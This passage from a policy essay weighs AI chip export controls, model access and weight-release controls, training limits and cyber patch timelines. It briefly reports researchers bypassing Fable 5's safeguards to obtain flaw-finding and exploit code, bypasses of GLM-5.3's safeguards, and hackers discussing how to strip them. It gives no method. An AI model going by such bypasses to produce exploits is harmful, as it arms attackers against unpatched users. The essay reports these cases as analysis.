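Another large part came from a single lapse. Lennart Heim, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), says the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made about three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, for a Chinese company acting as a proxy for Huawei. Together, the dies could provide about as much computing power as a million H100s. Heim thought smuggling was tiny by comparison, typically tens of thousands of chips. According to Epoch AI's later figures, smuggling and the TSMC dies together probably supplied more than half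 of China's compute.

China's production of AI chips is small and may shrink relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, but Nvidia's chips are so much faster that Huawei's would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power in total. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

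Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that how much power the computers could draw. They then inferred from records of Huawei's sales which chips it had installed. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

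If Horinger's chips averaged 40 per cent of their top speed for 100 days, they could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The real figure is probably lower, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, but it would still be enough to train a very capable model. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, then in about 14 months a model trained at Horinger could match any model that could be trained at Colossus 2 today, though by then the owner of Colossus 2 could be training a better one.

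### The same chips as twenty agents or a hundred thousand

Heim's argument for the controls depends more on how much AI work a country can do than on who has the best model. He expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 and thought this would be little evidence of whether the controls were working. He compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many units, try as many designs or spread its costs as well as a manufacturer with ten factories. In the same way, a country with less compute can put enough of it into one training run to produce a competitive model, but it will have fewer leading companies, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users.

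Horinger gives an idea of the quantities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 TB of memory and an Ascend 910C has 128 GB, so 16 of these chips can hold one copy with room to spare. Suppose each copy serves 20 agents at once, and each agent writes 25 tokens a second. An agent then writes a million tokens, enough for a long piece of work, in about 11 hours. A good operator could probably get more tokens per second from the chips, but the ratios between the rows below don't depend on the speed.

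| Ascend 910Cs in use | Copies of K3 | Agents at once | Million-token tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 20 | 43 |
| 10,500, a tenth of Horinger's | 656 | 13,000 | 28,000 |
| 105,000, all of Horinger's | 6,562 | 131,000 | 283,000 |

If controls had left Huawei with a tenth of these chips, the site would run a tenth as many agents, each as capable as before. Only the first row is within easy reach of a criminal group.

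Twenty agents, or even one, are enough to cause harms that require only one success. In Epoch AI's test on Firefox, for example, GLM-5.3 built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. A working page works on every visitor who hasn't yet received the fix, so attacking more people takes almost no additional AI. Biological weapons are similar, since a group with one workable plan gains little from having a hundred thousand.

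Other attacks need many agents. Ordinary programs already scan the internet for known flaws, but finding a new way into each network takes more work. If an attacker wanted agents to use a million tokens on each of a million organisations, all of Horinger could finish in three and a half days, a tenth of it in five weeks, and a single copy of the agent in 63 years.

Mass surveillance also needs scale. Anthropic worries that AI could free authoritarian governments from their dependence on human enforcers. Using K3 to read 10,000 tokens a day about each of China's 1.4 billion people would occupy roughly all of Horinger, even though models read more efficiently than they write. A government would more likely screen the material with a much smaller model and send K3 only what looked suspicious, in which case a chip shortage would matter far less.

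Automated research may be the most important case. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. More compute allows a laboratory to run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so Parrack thinks the advantage makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of the advantage in compute.

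Limits on scale also lose their effect over time if the harm takes a fixed amount of work. Better software cuts the compute needed to run a model of given quality by a little over a factor of three each year, even on old chips. In about two years, a tenth of Horinger could therefore run as many agents of today's quality as the whole site can now. Chip controls can at most delay a government from probing a million networks, but they can keep it from running as many agents as a better-supplied rival. That matters in research, in economic competition and wherever the outcome between attackers and defenders depends on how much effort each side puts in.

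Heim and Parrack both argue in these relative terms. Heim argues that with about ten times China's compute, the United States can employ about ten times as many "virtual employees" in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. Parrack puts the ratio at nine and adds that the ratio of compute left after research grows if China tries to keep up at the frontier. Suppose China has one unit of compute and spends half of it on research. The United States can match that half and have 8.5 of its nine units left, 17 times what China has left to run AI for everyone else. Parrack suggests that this would allow several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. That seems too optimistic as a general rule, since an attacker chooses where to strike and many of the defenders' chips will be in use for other work, such as writing code or answering customers.

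Some opponents of the controls agree with Heim that wide use of AI is important. The Internet Governance Project (2026) rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, and argues that a country gains more from using a technology across its economy than from developing it first. If so, limiting how much AI China can run could hurt it more than a few months' lag in its best model. But this is true only if a chip shortage is holding back adoption, because companies that lack the staff or software to use AI would gain little from another data centre.

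The shortage also limits what China can sell abroad. Asia Society argues that selling Nvidia chips to Chinese laboratories would free Huawei's scarce chips for export. Consistent with this argument, Huawei put off its international launch because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026). Large legal sales could quickly ease the shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It would also more than double the two million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025.

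### What the small capability gap shows

Critics point out that China is only months behind with perhaps a tenth of the compute. One critic, writing on the legal and security site Lawfare, calls the controls "a cautionary tale" because three years of tightening opened no durable gap and the existing gap narrowed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) acknowledges that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but notes that DeepSeek still released a highly competitive model by managing memory better and using synthetic data. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* makes a similar point about DeepSeek's V4, which beat GPT-5.4 on competitive programming tests.

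Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) replies that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by evading the controls. It cites smuggling, including a case in which American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites renting chips in South-East Asia, which the controls did not then cover, and distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting these competitors, but Epoch AI's smuggling estimates support part of its account. Those estimates also mean that nobody has yet observed the effect of tightly enforced controls.

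The delay formula suggests that even well-enforced controls could produce only a short lag. If a follower has a fixed fraction of the leader's compute and both increase their compute 2.5× a year, the follower trails by the same number of months however long the controls last.

| Leader's compute, relative to the follower's | Lag at 3× a year | Lag at 10× a year | Lag at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
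| 3.5 times | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 9 times | 13 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 25 times | 19 months | 12 months | 8 months |

In the table, the yearly rate is the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. The first row uses Parrack's comparison of single laboratories and gives lags close to those measured in hacking. The second row uses his national ratio. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang, gives figures that fit the second row fairly well, with roughly seven times the compute and a lead of six to nine months. A short lag is therefore to be expected even if the controls hold a rival to a small fraction of the leader's compute, so critics are wrong to treat it as proof that the controls have failed. But defenders can't treat the large compute gap as proof of a large lead in models, because a ninefold gap may amount to a lead of only eight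 months.

Defenders of the controls have a harder time explaining why the lag narrowed. China's share of the world's AI chips fell while its models moved closer to the frontier, and a wider compute gap should have lengthened the lag if nothing else had changed. More distillation could explain the narrowing, and so could rented chips, which neither kind of national count attributes to China. If Anthropic is right about these routes, closing them should make the lag grow. If they are closed and the lag stays at a few months, the case for using controls to hold back the frontier will be much weaker.

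Anthropic thinks closing the routes could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. At 10× a year, a 12-month lead would require the leader to have 25 times the follower's compute, which is conceivable if Huawei's output really falls to 1 per cent of Nvidia's. A 24-month lead would require 625 times the follower's compute, which is not conceivable unless followers' progress also slows. Anthropic expects it to slow, because Chinese laboratories would lose the benefit of distillation and could run fewer experiments. That could well lengthen the lag, but followers would still learn from whatever the leaders published or failed to keep secret.

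It is also uncertain how much of the compute gap the controls caused, because Chinese companies have less money to spend on chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Brookings notes that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Beijing has also held back imports of H200s. Still, the controls must account for some of the gap, because people wouldn't have smuggled hundreds of thousands of chips into China if it already had enough.

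This evidence better supports the claim that chip controls limit the scale of a country's AI use than the claim that they hold back its best model. A shortage of chips directly limits how many instances of a model a country can run, but its effect on the quality of the best model depends on copying, secrecy and how a developer divides its compute.

The effect of chip controls also depends on how concentrated each country's compute is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to trail by only three to six months despite America's fivefold advantage in compute, because the lead depends on the compute in a single project. It estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. If Beijing pooled most of China's roughly 10 per cent, one Chinese developer could have about as large a share as OpenAI. But chips that are training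 a new model can't serve users at the same time. While Horinger's chips were training one, the site would have none left for its 131,000 agents.

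## Can other controls hold a fixed capability back?

A government can also try to control the models themselves, by deciding who may use them, who may hold their weights and whether a developer may publish them. The United States tried to control use in June 2026, with an order that lasted 18 days.

### The order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

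On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare noted that the United States had applied export controls to chips before, but never to an AI model.

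Six days later, members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department who could restore access, what criteria it had used and whether other developers would get similar letters (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

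The department eased the controls in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a letter of 26 June let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models and to warn them quickly of serious bypasses.

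The order probably didn't keep the behaviour in the Amazon report away from anyone. When Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models, many found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. One of those models was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which no American order could switch off. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. The government may also have feared that this kind of bypass would lead to others, and eventually to everything Mythos 5 could do, which was far more than any open-weight model could do in June.

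Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such restrictions when comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. His argument applies to the flaws in the Amazon report but not to the full abilities of Mythos 5, which had no open-weight equal until Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Even a perfectly enforced order would therefore have delayed foreign access to that level of skill at attacking networks by less than five months.

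Falling compute requirements leave a closed model's safeguards intact but let more developers build an equal model without them, so access control works only until one of those developers publishes such a model. Access control can delay this somewhat by making distillation harder. If copying a stronger model through distillation cuts the compute a follower needs fivefold, and compute requirements fall 10× a year, preventing the copying would add about eight months to the follower's wait. But a licence requirement for foreigners is a clumsy way to prevent it, because the people Anthropic accuses of copying its models used thousands of fraudulent accounts and would presumably lie about their nationality too.

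The order also had drawbacks while it was in force. Axios reported that allied countries lost cyber capabilities they had been using. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and, according to Lawfare, advertised it as a model that any business could download and run regardless of borders. It was a poor substitute for Mythos 5, since testers rated it level with a closed model from February. Still, R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that each new restriction on American models pushes users toward models like GLM-5.2, which run without any provider monitoring their use. It reports that hackers on Russian-language platforms were soon discussing how to remove GLM-5.2's safety controls.

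### What export law can reach

The order's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation that lets the bureau tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered nearly all foreigners.

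A deeper problem is whether answering a prompt counts as an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its weights or code. The department might reply that a rival can copy a model by collecting enough answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. An engineer can do that with enough work, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version as an export.

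That seems right about the rules as they stood in June. The essay also relied on the bureau's long-held view that cloud computing is a service rather than an export, but in November the bureau extended its controls to large amounts of rented computing. The bureau could try to write a similar rule for access to models.

The law can restrict weights much more effectively when a developer keeps them private, because handing them over transfers the technology itself. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule would have banned exporting the weights of models above a certain training compute to countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies from the most trusted countries could have stored them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. But the capability a developer can reach without crossing a fixed compute threshold rises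 each year. If compute requirements fall 10× a year, a model trained just below the threshold next year can match one trained with nearly ten times the threshold this year.

The Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models, and the general export regulations also exclude software that its makers have already distributed widely. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress that a developer can't recall published weights, which is partly why the rules exempt them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

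A government can find the large clusters and hosting companies needed to run thousands of copies of a model. Controls on them could hold back harms that require many copies, but the hardware needed to run a single copy falls below every current licensing threshold.

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, observes that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. The best-known case is encryption. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. A licence requirement for publishing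 weights could face a similar fight in court, because it is unclear whether the US constitution protects weights as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

### Decisions not to publish

A developer can withhold its weights without any legal dispute. This blocks private use of that model, but it doesn't stop others from training their own, and more developers can do so as the compute requirement falls. The capability therefore becomes public when the least cautious of them publishes its weights.

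Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety controls, which was only slightly longer than the usual delay. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released its weights on 27 July. Moonshot waited 12 days with K3.1 Pro. The extra work on GLM-5.3's safeguards didn't achieve much, since Anthropic's researchers later got past them in most of their tests.

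If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, that might have delayed access to its capabilities by about ten weeks, until the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. K3.1 Pro is at least comparable at attacking networks. The delay could have been longer for building exploits, which was K3's weak point and which the British testers did not measure in K3.1 Pro. Several developers now publish models within months of each other, so withholding one company's model delays a capability only until the next release.

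A government can make the same decision for all its developers at once, and China may be moving toward doing so. In July, Lawfare doubted that Beijing would want its companies to keep publishing ever more powerful models with safeguards that anyone could remove. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse. The draft covers running restricted models on servers overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or an app. The draft is nearly the reverse of the American order in June, which restricted use.

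The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. If Chinese companies would still need a licence to publish new weights, officials could block releases they thought dangerous. But they could also approve every release, and the ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

Because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, a Chinese veto would matter more than an American one. On Sebastian Raschka's general index, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 111 days further behind the closed frontier at release than K3.1 Pro had been. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing and nobody else filled the gap, the public would wait roughly three or four months longer for a given level of general ability. This estimate is rough because it compares only two models, but it suggests that even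 a complete Chinese ban would delay public access by months rather than years unless other countries joined it.

The United States has focused on closed models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* criticised the government in August for leaving open-weight models out of its voluntary safety review. One argument for the omission is that testing an open-weight model reveals little, because anyone planning harm will first remove the guardrails, sometimes within minutes. But testers could remove the guardrails too. By October the administration had a broader framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. It had not published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

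### Tracking chips, securing weights and adding safeguards

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a nonproliferation strategy that combines several controls to stop terrorists and other malicious users from getting a model that could help them cause a catastrophe. Toner distinguished frontier targets from fixed-capability targets in response to their proposal. She describes the strategy as having three parts. Compute security means tracking where advanced chips are so that they don't spread. Information security means guarding the weights of dangerous models against theft. Safeguards make a model less likely to help ordinary users with an attack.

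The combination is sensible for a new capability that only a few companies have. A terrorist group might train its own model, steal somebody else's or misuse one through a website, and chip tracking, security and safeguards each block one of these routes. But chip tracking becomes less effective as the number of chips needed for training falls. Good security can protect a developer's weights for years, but it doesn't protect other developers' weights. Safeguards stay useful as long as the developer hosts the model, but they lose most of their value once anyone publishes an equally capable one.

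The strategy works only if every developer with a dangerous model keeps it private. That may be realistic with four such developers, all in countries that cooperate, but probably not with forty. Falling compute requirements increase the number of developers who can build such a model.

Toner supports some other controls for limited purposes. She thinks it is valuable that developers keep frontier models private and that open equivalents appear only after a lag. She is pessimistic about using features built into chips to defend against terrorists, but thinks that with much more technical work these features might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

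### Limits on training and research

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett tries to avoid having to contain dangerous models by preventing anyone from training them. He builds on an international agreement that Aaron Scher and others proposed in 2025. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all large clusters into monitored data centres. Devices on the chips would check that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. States would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or makes models easier to train across scattered clusters.

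People could keep using existing models as long as none was catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained one that was, they could delete it, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves others along the way. Governments would then have to contain the model, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

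Both the compute limit and the size of cluster that escapes monitoring have to fall as the compute requirement falls. Suppose a dangerous model takes ten thousand H200s running for 100 days with today's methods. The table shows how many chips the same model would take later, at three rates of decline. The lowest rate, 1.5× a year, represents a world where research restrictions mostly work.

| Years from now | Chips needed at 1.5× a year | Chips needed at 3× a year | Chips needed at 10× a year |
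|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 6,700 | 3,300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,400 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 370 | 10 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 120 | 1 |

If inspectors monitored only clusters of more than 100 chips, the regime would hold for two years at 10× a year, just over four at 3× and more than eleven at 1.5×. These figures are calculated from the delay formula and are slightly too high, because someone willing to train for 400 days would need a quarter as many chips.

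The compute limit would also start to forbid ordinary work. It would have to begin below 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and if it fell tenfold each year, after two years it would be down to about the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Many companies and some universities train models with that much compute for harmless purposes.

A developer might also evade the limits by splitting one training run among many small, legal clusters. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would create, or leaving detection to intelligence agencies. He also suggests lowering the size at which monitoring begins, but acknowledges that this would make monitoring harder and more intrusive.

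Restricting research slows the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, which no other control in the proposal does. Barnett thinks some restriction would probably be necessary for any pause longer than a few months. He proposes tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can push the frontier forward, so a government might expose a secret project by recruiting many of them.

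The small numbers may not help for long. Barnett's catalogue of past innovations shows that researchers could have made about half of them with eight H100s, so inspectors couldn't find this work by looking for big clusters. AI systems are also beginning to do the research, and one did so for the March 2026 record for retraining GPT-2. Inspectors can't interview a program running on someone's server, and Barnett concedes that automated research would make his restrictions far less effective. The restrictions would also have to apply worldwide, because one country that allowed the research could publish the results for everyone else.

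### Is the monitoring worth its cost?

Toner objects that a serious attempt at indefinite nonproliferation would be ineffective and damaging to freedom, as in her comparison with uranium. The table above suggests that, at 10× a year, inspectors who start with a few hundred enormous buildings would have to inspect small businesses within three years and private homes within four.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments to respond to this erosion by demanding more power. They regard export controls on chips as modest, but argue that because adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months, a government determined to deny those capabilities would have to restrict open-weight models and then access to closed ones. It might go on to require approval for each new release and limit where researchers can travel. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and occasional military confrontation,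 but governments could build them once, whereas they would have to keep extending controls on AI and on whatever comes after it. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who favour such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

Their essay gives three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and needs an unusually strong justification. It acts on expected harm rather than harm that has occurred, it burdens people who haven't caused the harm, and it bypasses normal government process. The June order shows all three. Lutnick acted on a possible misuse, the order cut off Anthropic's customers, and the department issued it by private letter without review by other agencies. Such a drastic order against two models from one cooperative company makes the fear of escalation harder to dismiss.

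Barnett's partial answer is to limit small buyers' chip purchases and let them rent from large data centres instead, so that inspectors could watch a few big sites rather than thousands of offices. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. Renting would make monitoring easier, but data centres would have to examine what their customers were running, and the policy would not cover chips that people already own.

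A more basic reply is that some capabilities may be too dangerous to let spread at all. If one group with one model could kill millions of people, a society might reasonably accept inspections that would be outrageous for preventing credit-card fraud. Toner agrees with much of this reasoning, including that enough people would attempt such attacks, that a single one could be catastrophic and that nobody can currently prevent them all. She prefers to use the delay to build defences, but acknowledges that this could fail if AI advances very quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution either, and note that Americans accepted much wider FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

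The reply is a good argument for accepting burdensome controls, but it doesn't make them last any longer. If the compute requirement falls 10× a year, a capability that needs ten thousand chips today will need a hundred in two years, however dangerous it is. If no defence against it is possible, tracking chips and guarding weights would mostly postpone the catastrophe. Anyone who thinks a capability must never spread therefore has to support restrictions on research as well, since only a much slower fall in the requirement could stretch the delay to a decade or more. Those restrictions are the hardest to verify and probably the most intrusive, because they govern what people may study and publish.

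When Toner presses supporters of nonproliferation, she finds that they often want only to delay open releases by a year or two and keep China from stealing frontier models, which is close to her own view. Many of them are also at least as worried about AI systems escaping human control as about misuse. She is less confident that societies could adapt to that danger, since nobody has experience of machines more capable than people. She objects to nonproliferation as a response to misuse, but doesn't extend that objection to limits on the frontier.

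The reply also depends on limiting training before the capability exists, and for some capabilities it is too late. Anyone can already download a model that breaks into simulated company networks. If Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 is right, it is also too late for a training limit to prevent the first model that meaningfully helps people with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon. A limit could still prevent the first model that replaces the experts needed to develop a new kind of biological weapon, unless another developer has already made such a model.

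## What is a delay of months or years worth?

A delay is worth something only if people use it to prepare, so its value depends on how long the preparation takes. Six extra months is plenty of time to install a software update but very little to rebuild a power grid's control systems.

Toner's adaptation buffer runs from the first clear sign of a dangerous capability to its wide availability, so it can begin before any model has the capability. Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread, as chip controls and keeping model weights private are meant to do, or by recognising the danger earlier. Toner supports both and praises developers for testing how much their models help people make biological weapons.

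Earlier warning can add a lot of time to prepare. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already opened. Acting on that warning gave about a year and a half more than waiting for Anthropic's firmer judgement of September 2026. By comparison, a tenfold cut in a rival's compute adds only a year if compute requirements fall tenfold each year. But early warnings are less certain, and governments may hesitate to spend billions on a danger that tests have not yet confirmed.

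### What people can do with the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a framework for planning the preparation. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Chip controls act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three without changing which capabilities exist or who has them.

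One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through international agreements to track and prosecute the attackers. Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, for instance by having engineers find and fix the flaws it relies on beforehand. Remedy limits the damage once the grid is down, with backup power for hospitals and regular drills in restarting the system.

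These measures differ in how much warning they need. A software fix removes one flaw, but a hospital's backup generator supplies power whatever caused the outage, so the hospital can install it without knowing what next year's models will do.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out and measuring whether they work. Knowing what to do is often not enough. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood, and much of the trouble in cybersecurity also comes in carrying out responses and measuring whether they work.

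### How quickly organisations fix software

Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that the median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days in the year to October 2025, up from 32 the year before. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of the critical flaws on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11.

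Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, which is much longer than a typical fix takes. Flaws that organisations leave open are a bigger problem, because an extra six months won't protect a machine that nobody plans to update.

These figures also predate the models of 2026, which can find flaws much faster than people can fix them.

### What early access achieved in 2026

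In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws within about six weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

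Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By 22 May it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. The dashboard that Openwall (2026) quotes counts flaws of every severity and shows an even smaller share patched, with 97 known patches for 1,596 reported flaws.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the small number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If it was no better, early access gave defenders less of an advantage, because attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models they already had. Anthropic's data do suggest that most of the flaws were real. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws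 that Mythos rated serious. They confirmed 91 per cent as genuine but rated only 62 per cent as serious.

The count also came early, when the project was only about 45 days old. Software makers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But Anthropic acknowledged that the low number also reflected a real problem. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that backlogs have forced some programmes for reporting flaws to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

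Companies fixing their own code did better. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale. For open-source software, more maintainers might therefore have helped more than a stronger model.

The weights of GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model with hacking skills similar to Mythos Preview's, came out just under five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Suppose a partner found a flaw one month after the announcement, the maintainer patched it in the average two weeks and users took Verizon's median of 43 days to install the patch. Users would have installed it almost two months before GLM-5.3 arrived. If the maintainer had taken the full 90 days, they would have installed it nearly three weeks after GLM-5.3 arrived.

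Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 needed between 12 and 48 hours to build an attack in Epoch AI's test on Firefox, but Firefox ships updates only once a week. Defenders have only a day or two after such a fix appears, so for these flaws it no longer matters that open models trail closed ones by months. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship.

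Their attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla had spent the spring searching Firefox with a stronger model, yet GLM-5.3 found a flaw that was unpatched in the autumn. Programmers may have introduced it after the search. If not, the stronger model or the people using it missed a flaw that a weaker model could find.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Little seemed to change in the first weeks after GLM-5.3's release. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

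Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, concluded from the quiet that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He thought there would have been more incidents, but he expected an acceleration rather than a completely new level of risk.

A wave of announcements of critical flaws in popular software followed, in what people called "Black October". At the end of the month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had warned of a period of instability. He thought the chaos had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products, and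 that public infrastructure had not gone down.

Lambert's distinction between hard work for technology companies and failing infrastructure is useful, but the quiet September was weak evidence for his original claim. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview and other models to fix flaws. If attackers had got Mythos Preview in April, they would have faced software without those fixes. Black October is not clear evidence against him either, because an announcement of a flaw often means a defender found it first.

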